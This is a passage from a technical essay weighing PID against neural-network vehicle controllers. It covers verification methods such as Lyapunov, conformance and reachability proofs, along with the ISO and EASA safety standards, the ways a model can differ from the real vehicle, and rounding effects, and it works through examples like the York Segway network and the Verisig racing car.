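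Reachability tools have the same limitation. In tests by Xie and Alanwar, the standard Taylor method returned "unknown" for two loops that the Chebyshev method proved safe. When Flow* failed on one part of the Mountain Car problem, only a simulation showed that the controller was at fault.

### How far from the target the proof reaches

A Lyapunov function V often works only near the target. The region of attraction is the set of starting states from which a loop returns to its target, and a proof usually covers part of it. To find such a part, an engineer looks for a level such that V falls at every state where its value is below that level. Showing that V falls throughout a box isn't enough, because the vehicle's state might leave the box before it settles.

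One common method encloses each S-shaped neuron between two straight lines through the origin, which together form a sector. Suppose a robot's lean x, in degrees, grows by 5% per step, while a network corrects it by 0.2 · tanh(x):

x⁺ = 1.05x − 0.2 · tanh(x)

For leans of up to 3 degrees, tanh(x) lies between 0.33x and x. Each step therefore multiplies the lean by a number between 0.85 and 0.984, so the robot recovers. For leans of up to 5 degrees, the lower bound drops to 0.2x and the multiplier could reach 1.01, so the proof fails. The robot does fail to recover from a lean of 5 degrees, which grows to 5.05 in one step. The true limit for recovery is just under 4 degrees.

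With more states and neurons, a sector-based proof can fail even when the loop is stable, because sectors allow combinations of outputs that the network never produces. Yin, Seiler and Arcak developed a sector-based method in 2021 and applied it to several systems, including a vehicle's lateral control. Korda describes such sectors as typically inexact and presents the polynomial conditions as an exact alternative.

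The polynomial conditions can't describe tanh or the sigmoid exactly, so in 2025 Detailleur and colleagues designed smooth activation functions that behave like the usual ones but have exact polynomial descriptions. They also extended the method to a broader class of networks, including some with memory, and allowed a richer choice of V. Their software maximises the estimated region of attraction directly, whereas earlier versions enlarged it only indirectly. This last change may matter most for vehicles, because a stability proof that covers a balancing robot only up to a lean of half a degree is of little use.

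Engineers can also combine the two methods. Reachability analysis can cover the first few seconds from a wide range of starting states, until every enclosure lies inside the region near the target that the Lyapunov function certifies. The Lyapunov function then covers the rest of the trip.

### A test that would settle the dispute

In the competition benchmarks, proofs about neural-network controllers cover only seconds, but the steering proof by Tuncali and colleagues and the crosswind proof by Daggitt and colleagues have no time limit. Both use simple models of a car on a straight road, however, and it isn't clear how often such proofs succeed for a realistic vehicle.

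A convincing test would use a vehicle model that includes actuator limits, sampling, delay and bounded disturbances, with starting states that cover normal operation. Engineers would train perhaps 100 networks for this model from different random starting weights and try to prove that each one keeps the vehicle within its limits for unlimited time. They would try to prove the same for a PID controller with its limiter and gain table, since the matrix equation is no longer enough to determine whether that loop does so either.

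If the software certified most of the networks over the whole operating range, the time limit would no longer be a reason to prefer PID. PID would keep a practical advantage if the software certified only a small region around the target, or only networks trained specially for verification. The engineers would also have to look for counterexamples whenever the software failed to certify a network, because without counterexamples, a low success rate could mean either that the networks were unsafe or that the tools were too weak.

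## What the controller must be shown to do, and what safety standards accept

A proof establishes only the property that someone wrote down, however long a period it covers. Safety standards also require developers to show where that property came from and how each part of the controller serves it. An engineer can explain the role of every gain in a PID controller, but not of any individual weight in a neural network. Defenders of PID can treat this as a reason to keep neural controllers out of safety-critical vehicles. Supporters of verification can reply that nobody needs to know what each weight is for if the network as a whole is proven to meet its requirements.

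### From a requirement to a gain

Suppose that when the driver chooses a new set speed, the cruise-control car has to complete 98% of the resulting change in speed within 8 s. An engineer can calculate the gains from this requirement. If Kd is half of Kp, the controller's transfer function is Kp(0.5s + 1). The plant's transfer function has the same factor, 0.5s + 1, in its denominator, so the derivative term exactly cancels the engine lag. The loop then behaves as a simple lag with a time constant (the time it takes to complete 63% of a change) of

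m / (b + Kp)

where m is the car's mass and b its drag coefficient. A simple lag completes 98% of a change in 3.9 time constants. With Kp = 450 the time constant is 1000/500 = 2 s, so the car takes 7.8 s. If the requirement were 4 s instead, the same formula would give Kp = 950. The integral gain comes from a different requirement, that the final error be zero, and the engineer would have to recheck the settling time after adding it.

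No such calculation gives the value of a weight in the 64-neuron speed network. Doubling any hidden neuron's three input weights and bias, and halving its weight in the output layer, leaves the network's commands unchanged, because ReLU(2z) = 2 · ReLU(z). The same holds for any positive factor, so a requirement about the car's behaviour can't determine the weight's value, since infinitely many values give the same behaviour.

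An engineer can still set a requirement on the combined effect of the weights. For example, the command could be required to rise by 400 to 500 N for every m/s of speed error in every linear piece, which the engineer could check by enumerating the pieces. If the network fails this check, the engineer has to retrain it, which may change all 321 parameters. With a PID controller, the engineer would know which gain to change and by how much.

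### A Segway controller as the specification

Researchers at the University of York used an existing controller as the specification for a neural network instead of writing a new one. In *Process-Algebraic Semantics for Verifying Intelligent Robotic Control Software*, Attala, Yan and colleagues (2025) proved that a small network closely imitates part of the software of a Segway, a two-wheeled balancing robot. The software has three controllers, for the robot's lean, speed and rotation, and combines their outputs to set the speed of each motor. Attala (2023) explains in *Verification of RoboChart Models with Neural Network Components* that a network could have replaced all three, but the project replaced only the lean controller because its main purpose was to show how a network fits into a larger system.

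The software calls this controller AnglePID, but it has no integral term, as Attala, Cavalcanti and Woodcock, in *Modelling and Verifying Robotic Software that uses Neural Networks*, point out. It multiplies the angle error by one gain and the rate of change by another, then adds the results. The replacement has two inputs, one hidden neuron and one output, with five parameters in total. Attala lists their values. Rounded, the network computes

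y = ReLU(0.745 · ReLU(1.228a + 0.133r + 0.125) − 0.108)

where a is the angle error and r is its rate of change. The software scales both inputs to lie between 0 and 1 before they reach the network, and converts the output back to the robot's own units.

The specification requires the network to take in its inputs and issue its output in an order that the original controller allows, with each output differing from the original's by at most a tolerance, ε. The York researchers call this relation conformance. They describe the robot's software in RoboChart, a diagram language with a precise mathematical meaning, and treat each neuron as a small process that exchanges messages with others. The theorem prover Isabelle then reduces conformance to the numerical statement that, for every pair of inputs, the two controllers' outputs differ by at most ε.

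The network verifier Marabou checks that statement. Attala and colleagues divide the range of each input into 100 intervals, which gives 10,000 squares. The original controller's output rises with both inputs, so on each square it is lowest at one corner and highest at the opposite corner. The network passes if its output stays within ε of both values on every square.

Suppose the original computed 0.9a + 0.1r, and both inputs lie between 0.50 and 0.51. Its output then also lies between 0.50 and 0.51. With ε = 0.085, the network's output has to stay between 0.425 and 0.585 throughout the square, so that it is within 0.085 of every value the original can produce there.

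The proof succeeded with a tolerance of 0.085 on the normalised scale, plus 10⁻⁶ because Marabou cannot express strict inequalities. A smaller tolerance needs more intervals. In this example, the original's output varies by 0.01 within a square, so even a perfect copy would fail the test if the tolerance were less than 0.01.

The 2023 paper by Attala and colleagues used looser limits, set at ε below the lowest value and ε above the highest. In the same square, these limits would have allowed any output between 0.415 and 0.595, so the true error could have reached 0.095. The 2025 version corrects this.

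The network itself is simpler than the method suggests. When both inputs lie between 0 and 1, the hidden neuron is always on, because its weights and bias are all positive. Multiplying out the formula gives

y = 0.915a + 0.099r − 0.014

except in a small corner where this would be negative and the output is zero instead. The network is therefore a proportional-derivative law with a slight offset. The difference between it and the original is linear on each of two regions, so it is largest at one of their six corner points, and an engineer with a calculator could find it exactly. If the 2025 proof used the weights listed in 2023, it is a demonstration of the method on a very easy case.

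### Conditions on the original controller

The method requires the original controller to read all its inputs and then issue its outputs in each cycle, with no memory of earlier cycles. An integral term depends on earlier cycles, so the proof can't cover a full PID controller as a single component.

In the cruise-control car, separate code adds up the error for the network. The proof could therefore compare only the part that turns three numbers into a command, and the engineer would verify the other code separately.

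The inputs must also be bounded, since Marabou can check only a finite number of squares. An accumulated error has no natural bound, so the code would have to limit it, as the car's windup protection does.

Finally, the original's output has to be monotonic, which here means it never falls when an input rises. Otherwise its lowest and highest values on a square might not be at the corners. A proportional-derivative law with positive gains is monotonic, but a gain table may not be. If a controller uses Kp = 500 for speed errors up to 4 m/s and Kp = 300 above that, its proportional term drops from 2,000 N to 1,200 N as the error passes 4 m/s. Isabelle's part of the proof doesn't need this condition or the bounds on the inputs, so a different verifier might not need them either.

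Conformance is useful because properties already proved for the original software carry over to the network. For example, Attala and colleagues proved that when the proportional gain is the only non-zero gain and the lean is within its limit, the software sets both motors to the lean angle times that gain. With the network in place, the same property holds to within a tolerance. Neither result shows that the robot stays upright, because the proof does not include the robot's motion.

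The deviation from the original controller can also grow as engineers replace one network with another because, as Attala notes, conformance is not transitive. If one network is within 0.085 of the original controller and a retrained network is within 0.085 of that network, the retrained one may be as much as 0.17 away from the original. Engineers should therefore compare every new version with the original controller.

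### What the tolerance guarantees

A small error in every command sounds harmless, but it can prevent a balancing robot from ever standing upright. Suppose the robot's lean x, in degrees, grows by 5% per step, and the original controller corrects it by 0.2x:

x⁺ = 1.05x − 0.2x = 0.85x

The lean shrinks by 15% per step and approaches zero. Now replace the controller with a network whose correction is always within 0.1 degrees of the original's. The next lean is 0.85x + w, where w is the imitation error and lies between −0.1 and 0.1. The lean eventually comes as close as one likes to the range within

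0.1 / (1 − 0.85) = 0.67 degrees

of upright. This bound holds for every network that meets the tolerance, as long as the lean stays in the range that the proof covers.

The robot may never get any closer to upright than that. Consider the two-neuron network

ReLU(0.2x − 0.1) − ReLU(−0.2x − 0.1)

which makes no correction at all for leans of up to half a degree and corrects larger leans by 0.1 degrees less than the original. It meets the tolerance everywhere. But a robot that starts with a lean of 0.1 degrees leans a little more at each step, because nothing opposes the fall. It passes half a degree after 33 steps and finally settles at 0.67 degrees. The original controller would have brought it upright.

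The effect of a given tolerance depends on how strongly the original loop corrects the lean. If the original reduced the lean by only 1% per step, the same imitation error of 0.1 degrees could keep the robot leaning at 10 degrees. A robot with nonlinear dynamics or weak motors might be unable to recover from a lean that large.

The consequences are milder for the cruise-control car. If the command runs from 0 to 2,000 N, a tolerance of 0.085 allows an imitation error of up to 170 N. The engine lag smooths this error and can't enlarge it, so the error affects the car's speed no more than hills and gusts of up to 170 N would. Earlier calculations showed that the speed error stays within 1.42 m/s under disturbances of up to 500 N, so by proportion the imitation error adds at most 0.48 m/s. This assumes the command does not hit the engine's limits.

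A tolerance that shrinks near the target would restore convergence. If the network's correction always lies between 0.1x and 0.3x for positive x, and between 0.3x and 0.1x for negative x, each step multiplies the lean by a number between 0.75 and 0.95, so the robot returns to upright. These limits are linear, so existing solvers can check them.

The York network might fail such a test because of its offset. It outputs 0.492 when both inputs are at the middle of their ranges. If the ranges are symmetric about zero, these inputs mean the robot is upright and still, and the output should be 0.5.

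The tolerance should come from a requirement on the vehicle. The tolerance in Daggitt and colleagues' crosswind proof does, because they proved that it keeps the car on the road. Attala and colleagues agree that engineers should choose ε according to the system's needs, but their figure of 0.085 came from the calculation for one network, not from a limit on how far the Segway may lean.

### Why copy a controller at all

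There is no practical reason to copy the Segway's lean controller with a neural network. The network has five parameters in place of two gains, and at best it behaves the same way. Copying makes sense when the original is correct but too large or too slow. Attala cites an aircraft collision-avoidance system in which a network replaced a look-up table. The network needed a thousandth of the storage, ran faster and was slightly more accurate. Costa Vianna and colleagues also trained a copy of model predictive control that was much faster than the original.

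Conformance is a poor requirement for a network meant to control the vehicle better than PID. If the network can recover from large leans that the original controller cannot, it must issue different commands at those leans, so the proof fails where the network is an improvement. An engineer could widen the tolerance there, but would then prove little about what the network does.

A copied controller does have the advantage of being a complete specification. It determines the command for every input in the range to within ε, which rules out unexpected behaviour there. A safety envelope rules out only dangerous commands, so a car with a clear road ahead could accelerate and brake every second without violating it.

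An engineer could combine the two by using a narrow tolerance around the existing controller near the target and an envelope everywhere else. The York definition of conformance already allows this in principle, because it lets the specification permit several outputs for the same input. The step that uses Marabou assumes a single monotonic function, so that step would need to be extended.

### Road and aviation standards

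The main functional safety standard for road vehicles is ISO 26262, whose second edition dates from 2018. Engineers first list the hazards that a malfunction could cause, such as unintended acceleration. They rate each one by how severe the harm could be, how often the vehicle is in a situation where it could happen, and how easily the driver could prevent it. These ratings determine a level from A to D, and higher levels call for stricter methods. Engineers then derive software requirements from the hazards, trace those requirements through the design to the code, and test the code against them.

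ISO published a companion document on artificial intelligence, ISO/PAS 8800, in December 2024. It covers dangerous behaviour caused by an AI component's inadequate outputs, as well as by design errors and hardware faults. The addition of inadequate outputs matters for neural control because a network without programming errors can still command too much force. ISO can issue a PAS (publicly available specification) faster than a full international standard, and has to review it within three years.

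The central standard for aircraft software is DO-178C, from 2011. It sets five levels according to the effect of a failure, from catastrophic to none. At the stricter levels, engineers write high-level requirements, refine them into low-level requirements detailed enough to program from, and then write the code. They must be able to trace every piece of code to a requirement and every requirement to code.

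Aviation bodies have spent several years on rules for machine learning, most of which were still unfinished in December 2026:

| Document | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Electronic systems in road vehicles | Second edition, 2018 |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI in road vehicles | Published December 2024 |
| DO-178C | Aircraft software | Published 2011 |
| EASA Concept Paper, Issue 2 | Guidance on AI that assists or works with people | Published March 2024 |
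| EASA NPA 2025-07 | Detailed specifications for trustworthy AI | Proposed November 2025 |
| EASA Concept Paper, Issue 03 | Adds reinforcement learning and advanced automation | Proposed June 2026 |
| ED-324 / ARP6983 | Machine learning in aeronautical systems | Draft, due 31 December 2026 |

In November 2025, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposed a general framework in response to the EU's AI Act. A second proposal would apply this framework to the rules for particular areas of aviation, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September that the agency was moving towards such requirements.

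The industry standard, ED-324, is also late. A joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE, two bodies that write aviation standards, is drafting it. Slides by SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) gave a publication target of June 2026, but the committee's status page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, now lists the standard as a draft due at the end of December.

### Why requirements stop short of the weights

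The joint committee began with SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, a study whose stated purpose was to find out how and why the existing standards "cannot be reliably used" for AI. Much of the difficulty lies in going from requirements to code.

For the PID car, an engineer can refine "complete 98% of a speed change within 8 s" into "use Kp = 450 and Kd = 225", and a colleague can check the calculation. For the network, the low-level requirement would have to be something like "use a weight of 1.228". An engineer cannot derive that number from the 8 s limit, because the training software found it by adjusting all the weights until the results were good enough. *Finding Common Ground For Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, 2025) draws this distinction between functions that engineers infer from data and those they hard-code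 from requirements.

EASA (2026) takes a more moderate position in a paper for aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific, warning that the behaviour of a learned system "may be difficult to describe fully" by refining requirements in the usual way. This is clearly true of a network that recognises runways in camera images, because nobody can write a formula for what a runway looks like. Bezzecchi and colleagues list perception in poor visibility among the main reasons for using machine learning in aircraft.

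A low-level controller is a much easier case. Its inputs are a few physical quantities, and engineers can write precise requirements for the speed, the following distance or the lean. They can't refine those requirements into requirements for parts of the network, but they can train the network first and then prove that it meets them as a whole. DO-333, the 2011 formal methods supplement to DO-178C, lets engineers use proofs in place of some reviews and tests. A proof that the network meets its requirements could substitute for the missing refinement, although regulators would have to accept it as equivalent.

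Another common objection to neural networks, that they are non-deterministic, applies even less to this kind of controller. EUROCAE writes on its status page that AI systems, unlike other aircraft software, have "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities". Although training often involves chance, the finished speed network's calculation is deterministic.

### Full code coverage from one test

Code coverage measures how much of a program the tests have run. Statement coverage counts lines, and branch coverage counts the outcomes of each decision. The strictest common measure, modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), also requires tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. DO-178C requires MC/DC for software whose failure could be catastrophic, and ISO 26262 highly recommends it at level D.

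Code coverage is useful for conventional controllers because engineers write each branch for a reason. If the tests of a PID controller never run the line that freezes the integral term, no test has pushed the engine to its limit, and the engineer knows what to test next.

The code of a neural network has almost no branches. It is a loop that multiplies, adds and replaces negative results with zero, and every neuron uses the same few lines. A single test can therefore cover the whole loop while checking the network's output for only one set of inputs. In the York network, if both inputs are 0, the hidden neuron is on because its total is 0.125, and the output neuron is off because 0.745 × 0.125 − 0.108 is slightly below zero. This test runs every line of the loop and both outcomes of its only decision. Since that decision has a single condition, the test also achieves full MC/DC.

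Writing separate code for each neuron would not help much. The York network's hidden neuron never switches off in its permitted range, so no valid test could run the off branch. In the 64-neuron speed network, two tests could switch every neuron both on and off, if a suitable pair of inputs exists, but they would cover only two of what might be 43,745 linear pieces.

Researchers have proposed other measures that count the neurons, or combinations of neurons, that the tests switch on. These reveal more, but testing one point in every piece could still miss a dangerous command elsewhere in a piece. For a small controller, enumerating the pieces proves the limit, so there is little reason to measure how many the tests visit.

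Conventional coverage is still useful for the code around the network, which scales the inputs, adds up the error and switches to a fallback. Mistakes in that code are ordinary programming errors, which existing standards handle well.

### Evidence a regulator could accept

EASA suggests questions that an authority can ask an applicant, including what the system is for, what its operating limits are, how the applicant verified the model, and how anyone would notice if its performance deteriorated. An applicant with a three-input neural speed controller could answer most of these unusually well.

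The applicant would start with requirements for the vehicle, such as a maximum speed error on slopes of up to 5% and a minimum following distance, and then state the range of each network input. A proof covers only inputs within those ranges, so software on the vehicle would have to check each reading and switch to a fallback controller when one falls outside its range. Records of how often this happens would also show whether the vehicle was being used in conditions the applicant hadn't expected.

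The main evidence would be a proof that the closed loop meets the requirements with the final weights. The applicant would then have to show that the vehicle's computer runs the same network the verifier analysed. Attala did a small version of this by writing the Segway network in Java, C++ and Python and running all three on 30,000 inputs. Their outputs differed by at most 10⁻⁶, which is negligible compared with a tolerance of 0.085.

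A regulator would also need a reason to trust the verifier, since a bug in it could lead the regulator to approve an unsafe network. Marabou can produce a certificate when it finds no counterexample, and a separate program can check that certificate step by step. Attala and colleagues propose bringing these certificates into Isabelle, so that a single theorem prover would check the whole argument, but their tools don't yet do this automatically.

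EASA advises that AI-based tools may not need formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies their outputs. This clearly suits a learning program that proposes PID gains for an engineer to check. The same reasoning could apply to a program that trains a network, but only for the properties that the proof covers. For other properties, such as ride comfort, the regulator would still depend on tests and on knowing how the network was trained.

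EASA also wants the amount of evidence to match the risk and the degree of reliance on the AI. A network behind a proved monitor should therefore need less evidence of its own, because the vehicle relies on the monitor and the fallback for safety. The applicant would have to show that the network can reach the actuators only through the monitor. A network that controls the vehicle without a monitor would need the full proof.

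The way a network learned may make it harder to approve than its size does. EASA asks how an applicant selected and labelled the training data, which suits a network that imitates an existing controller, because it trains on recorded inputs and commands, but suits reinforcement learning less well, because the network generates its own data by trial and error in a simulator. The loader and drone controllers that outperformed PID learned this way. EASA first addresses reinforcement learning in the proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper, and EUROCAE doesn't expect to publish its analysis of what ED-324 lacks for such systems until June 2027. In the meantime, EASA encourages authorities to hold early, non-binding technical discussions with applicants, which would let them agree on what the proof has to cover before anyone trains the final network.

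## Whether a proof about a model holds for the vehicle

A regulator who accepts a proof still has to ask whether the real car behaves like the equations in it. The two can differ because passengers add mass, tyres wear, software adds delay and sensors give wrong readings. Defenders of PID can point to stability margins, which engineers have long used to allow for such differences, and can object that a proof about a neural network holds only for the verified model.

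Some differences between the model and the vehicle invalidate a proof for both neural-network and PID controllers. The following-distance proof assumed braking at 5 m/s², which stops a car from 30 m/s in 90 m. If ice limits braking to 1.5 m/s², the car needs 300 m with either controller. The choice of controller matters only when a better command could have kept the car safe.

### What a margin covers

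The cruise-control loop with Kp = 500, Ki = 100 and Kd = 100 stays stable with up to 2.25 s of extra delay, which is its phase margin expressed as time. Because the loop is linear, this limit is the same for an error of 0.1 m/s as for one of 10 m/s. It applies whether the delay comes from the sensor, the software or the engine.

Each margin measures how much of one kind of error the loop can tolerate when everything else matches the model. An extra 1 s of delay, well within the phase margin, reduces the gain margin from infinite to about 2.6. Both margins also apply only while the gain and delay stay constant and the command stays within the engine's limits.

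An engineer can calculate margins for a network too, by replacing it with the linear formula that holds near the target. The result applies only while the inputs stay in that linear piece. Suppose a network controls the 1,000 kg car while it tows a 1,000 kg trailer. To keep the arithmetic short, leave out drag and the engine lag, and let the network update its command once a second. It commands 1,000 N for every m/s of speed error, plus another 2,000 N for every m/s beyond 0.2 m/s in either direction. Near the target, each update changes the error e to

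e⁺ = e − 1000e/2000 = 0.5e

This linearised loop has a gain margin of 4, which means it stays stable until the force has four times its expected effect. Larger errors also shrink at every update, so the loop is stable from any starting error.

Now the driver unhitches the trailer. The same force has twice the effect, which is well within the margin, and small errors vanish in one update. But for errors above 0.2 m/s,

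e⁺ = e − (1000e + 2000(e − 0.2))/1000 = 0.4 − 2e

An error of 0.5 m/s becomes −0.6, then 0.8, −1.2 and 2.0 m/s, and keeps growing until the engine or brakes reach their limits. Any error above 0.4 m/s grows in the same way. A proportional controller with a gain of 1,000 everywhere would have removed the 0.5 m/s error in one update.

The network's slope is 3,000 N per m/s in the outer pieces, where the gain margin is only 1.33. An engineer who checked every piece would have found the problem. But in a loop with several states, that check may not be enough, because moving between pieces can cause instability, as it did with the lane-keeping gain table.

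The engineer can instead include the uncertainty in the proof. A verifier such as α,β-CROWN could treat the mass as an extra input between 1,000 and 2,000 kg, and the growing error would then be a counterexample. But the engineer has to anticipate that the mass could vary. A PID controller's stability margin also covers differences between the model and the vehicle that nobody anticipated, provided they act like extra gain or delay.

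### Keeping close to a trusted loop

*Validation of Neural Network Controllers for Uncertain Systems Using the Keep-Close Approach* (Zenati and Aouf, 2026) includes such uncertainties by comparing two closed loops. One contains the network and the uncertain plant, and the other is a linear loop that engineers already trust. Both start in the same state and follow the same target, and the proof bounds how far apart they can drift. This method compares the resulting motions, whereas the Segway proof by Attala and colleagues compared only the commands of two controllers.

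The two controllers' commands differ partly because the network imitates the trusted controller imperfectly, and partly because the two loops have drifted into different states. The mean value theorem gives the effect of the drift as the network's slope at some point between the two states, multiplied by the distance between them. Nobody knows which point, so the proof has to allow for a range of slopes. It encloses the remaining imitation error, and any force that the trusted model omits, between straight lines. Software then searches for a Lyapunov-like function that gives a number γ for which

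‖y − ŷ‖ < γ · √(‖d‖² + ‖x̂‖²)

Here y and ŷ are the outputs of the two loops, d is the target signal and x̂ is the state of the trusted loop. Double bars around a signal mean the square root of the sum of its squares over time.

The first test system was a simulated robot arm, 0.5 m long, whose network had one hidden layer of 13 tanh neurons. The trusted model treats the pull of gravity as proportional to the arm's angle θ, but the pull is proportional to sin θ. For angles up to 90 degrees, the difference lies between 0 and 0.364θ. With this uncertainty, the software returned γ = 0.040, which means a deviation of at most 4% by the measure above.

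This result does not guarantee that the arm stays within a band, although Zenati and Aouf plot it that way. A deviation of 1 radian lasting 0.01 s counts as only 0.1 in their measure, so a brief but large deviation could satisfy the bound. They derive a separate bound on the largest momentary deviation but do not give its value for the arm.

The published slopes are another reason to check the 4% figure. They imply that near the target the network pushes the arm away with a strength of 11.2 per radian, while gravity pulls it back with a strength of 10. The linearised arm would then drift away from its target, and no finite γ would be possible. Either a printed value is wrong or the calculation used other values.

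The second system was a simulated 600 kg capsule landing on Mars, controlled by a neural network with three hidden layers of 40 neurons each. The uncertainty was air drag, including the effect of a headwind of up to 20 m/s, and it stayed below 2% of the engine's maximum thrust. The calculated limits on the deviation were 10–20% for the three position coordinates and 1–2.5% for the velocities. In 100 simulated landings, the capsule started more than 8 km from the target in one direction and about 4 km in the other. It landed within 170 m of the target in the first direction and 460 m in the second.

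Neither example included an unknown delay, although the method allows for one. Zenati and Aouf acknowledge that their analysis leaves out sampling, rounding and computing time. It also requires a smooth network, so it would not cover the ReLU speed controller.

### Allowing for the worst sensor error

A sensor error affects the vehicle only through the controller, which acts on a false state. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) assumes that the worst error within stated limits occurs at every moment. The method works backwards in time on a grid of states, marking those in which the vehicle has failed and then every state from which some permitted error leads to failure. The vehicle is safe for the period covered if it starts in an unmarked state.

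At each grid point, the software has to find the error that pushes the vehicle most strongly towards failure. This is easy for a simple controller. In the first example, a simulated aircraft taxis at 5 m/s and has to stay within 10 m of the runway's centreline for 20 s. A large network estimates the aircraft's sideways position and heading from camera images. The controller multiplies each estimate by a fixed gain, adds the results and takes the tangent of the sum as its command. Over the range used, the command either only rises or only falls as an estimate increases, so the worst error is always at one of its limits and the software can calculate it exactly.

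Lin and colleagues set the error limits from a test set of simulated runway images. They could prove the aircraft safe with limits wide enough to include 99.68% of the observed errors. With limits that included 99.7%, the original controller gains failed the check, but some other gains passed. Each calculation took 2 s or less. About one in 300 of the observed errors was larger than the 99.68% proof allows. A single error of that size is unlikely to matter, because the proof already assumes the worst permitted error throughout the 20 s, but a long run of them could matter.

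The second example is a simulated rover that drives around obstacles at 1 m/s during the lunar night. Its controller is a network trained to imitate model predictive control. While the headlights are off, the maximum possible error grows by 0.1 m per second in each position coordinate and by 0.02 radians per second in heading, reaching 0.5 m and about 6 degrees after 5 s.

The network's command can rise and fall between these limits, so the worst error is hard to find. Lin and colleagues used α,β-CROWN to bound the command at each of 100 million grid points, which took about 30 minutes on one graphics processor. The backward calculation, which allowed for any command within the bounds, then took 20 s and produced a set of starting states from which the rover is safe for 5 s in the dark. This set was smaller for the network than for the original controller because of imitation errors and loose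 bounds.

The results determined when the rover had to switch on its headlights, which reset the error to zero. With the network, the headlights had to come on slightly earlier than with the original controller. Random testing would have been a poor substitute for the proof, because even 10,000 trials from each grid state missed many states from which the rover could crash under the original controller.

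On a simpler rover task, they compared their method with NNV, a tool that tracks sets of states. The region that NNV could not certify was 1.9 to 3.2 times as large as the region their method could not certify. However, with a grid of 100 points per variable, each additional state variable multiplies the computation by 100, so the method suits a low-level controller with three or four state variables better than a detailed vehicle model.

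Sensor errors can therefore make both kinds of controller unsafe, but their effects are easier to analyse for the simple one. The analysis of the two-gain controller was exact, and for unsafe gains the software could show which errors caused the failure. A failed proof for the network might have meant only that the bounds were too loose.

### The racing car in the hallway

Both of those studies used simulations. Ivanov and colleagues, who developed Verisig, had already tried verified networks on a real vehicle in their 2019 *Case Study*. The vehicle was a one-tenth-scale racing car that drove at up to about 2.4 m/s through hallways with right-angled turns. A network steered it directly from LiDAR distances. Each network had two hidden layers of 64 or 128 tanh neurons.

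The goal was to prove that the car stays at least 0.3 m from the walls for 7 s, starting anywhere in a 20 cm range across the hallway. Verisig had to split that range into slices of 0.5 cm or less. It verified seven of the 12 networks that used 21 LiDAR rays. For one network with 41 rays, it verified 98 of the 100 slices but did not finish the other two within a day. It could not verify any network with 61 rays, and a full LiDAR scan has 1,081 rays.

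Analysing the networks took only about 10% of the computing time. Most of the rest went on the car and its LiDAR. A ray can hit different walls depending on where the car is, and Verisig has to follow each possibility separately.

The researchers then drove the real car ten times with each of the 12 networks, first with most reflective surfaces covered and then in the ordinary hallway. They had trained half of the networks with a reinforcement learning method called DDPG and half with a newer one, TD3. Grouping their results by training method and by verification gives the following totals:

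| Networks | Safe runs, reflections covered | Safe runs, ordinary hallway |
|---|---|---|
| DDPG, verified (2) | 18 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| DDPG, not verified (4) | 36 of 40 | 20 of 40 |
| TD3, verified (5) | 46 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| TD3, not verified (1) | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

*Case Study* concludes that verification was strongly correlated with safe behaviour when the reflections were covered. The totals don't support this as a comparison between networks, because the verified networks were safe in 91% of those runs and the others in 90%. In the ordinary hallway, the training method predicted safe behaviour much better than verification did, and one verified network crashed in all ten runs.

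The LiDAR caused the crashes. In the model, every ray returns the distance to the wall it hits, but on the vehicle, a reflected ray made the wall look like open space. When the researchers removed five rays near the corner in simulation, the network that had crashed ten times was safe in only 24% of runs. They tried to train a network that could cope with such faults but failed. They did not test a PID controller.

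The difficulty of verifying a network did give some warning. The two verified DDPG networks needed finer slices (0.2 cm) than the five verified TD3 networks (0.5 cm), because the car's motion under DDPG control depended more sharply on where it started.

Costa Vianna and colleagues cited these LiDAR faults in 2021. The small networks that steered their simulated car took points on a planned path as input instead of raw distances. One version needed only three inputs, though it followed the path less closely than a version with 40. But a bad scan can still cause errors in the planned path. The method of Lin and colleagues could include a missing ray only as a very large error, because the reading jumps from the wall's distance to the sensor's 5 m maximum. A proof that has to allow for errors that large might well fail.

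### Rounding in the vehicle's computer

The rounding errors that many network proofs ignore also affect PID controllers, especially on fixed-point processors, which keep a set number of digits after the point. These processors are common in control because they are fast and cheap, according to *SMT-Based Bounded Model Checking of Fixed-Point Digital Controllers* (2014).

Suppose the cruise controller updates every 0.1 s and stores its integral term in whole newtons, dropping any fraction. With Ki = 100, an error of 0.05 m/s should add 0.5 N per update, but the computer adds nothing. Errors below 0.1 m/s never change the integral term, so the car can settle slightly below its set speed, even though the proof, which assumes exact arithmetic, rules this out. Updating every 0.01 s would make the problem worse by raising that threshold to 1 m/s. Storing more digits fixes it. A network that receives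 an accumulated error from similar code has the same problem.

Rounding can also make a control loop unstable. *Sound and Automated Synthesis of Digital Stabilizing Controllers for Continuous Plants* (2016) examines a published linear controller that was meant to stabilise its plant. The loop became unstable when each number had 4 bits for the whole part and 16 for the fraction. In *Bounded Model Checking of State-Space Digital Systems*, Monteiro (2016) also found linear controllers sensitive to the number of digits, and used automated verification to detect the failures.

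Networks usually run in floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of the errors this can cause. The function x/(1 + |x|), which some networks use in place of a sigmoid, always rises with x in exact arithmetic. In 32-bit arithmetic, it falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to 0.93749994 at x = 15.000003. A proof that relies on the function never falling would not hold for the running program.

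For a small controller, the resulting error in the command is tiny. Suppose the magnitudes of the terms that the 64-neuron speed network adds up total 20,000 N. Each 32-bit operation introduces a relative error of at most about 6 × 10⁻⁸, and each term passes through roughly 70 operations, so the command is off by less than 0.1 N. A proof that the command stays within 1,999 N in exact arithmetic would therefore guarantee that it stays within 2,000 N on the vehicle.

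For that calculation, the engineer needs to know how the vehicle's computer does arithmetic. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, show that the order of additions can matter. In 64-bit arithmetic that rounds down, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0, while 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1. They built networks with hidden behaviour that appears only with a particular order or precision, and these networks misled every verifier they tested. Someone has to plant such behaviour deliberately, so it mainly concerns manufacturers that buy networks from suppliers.

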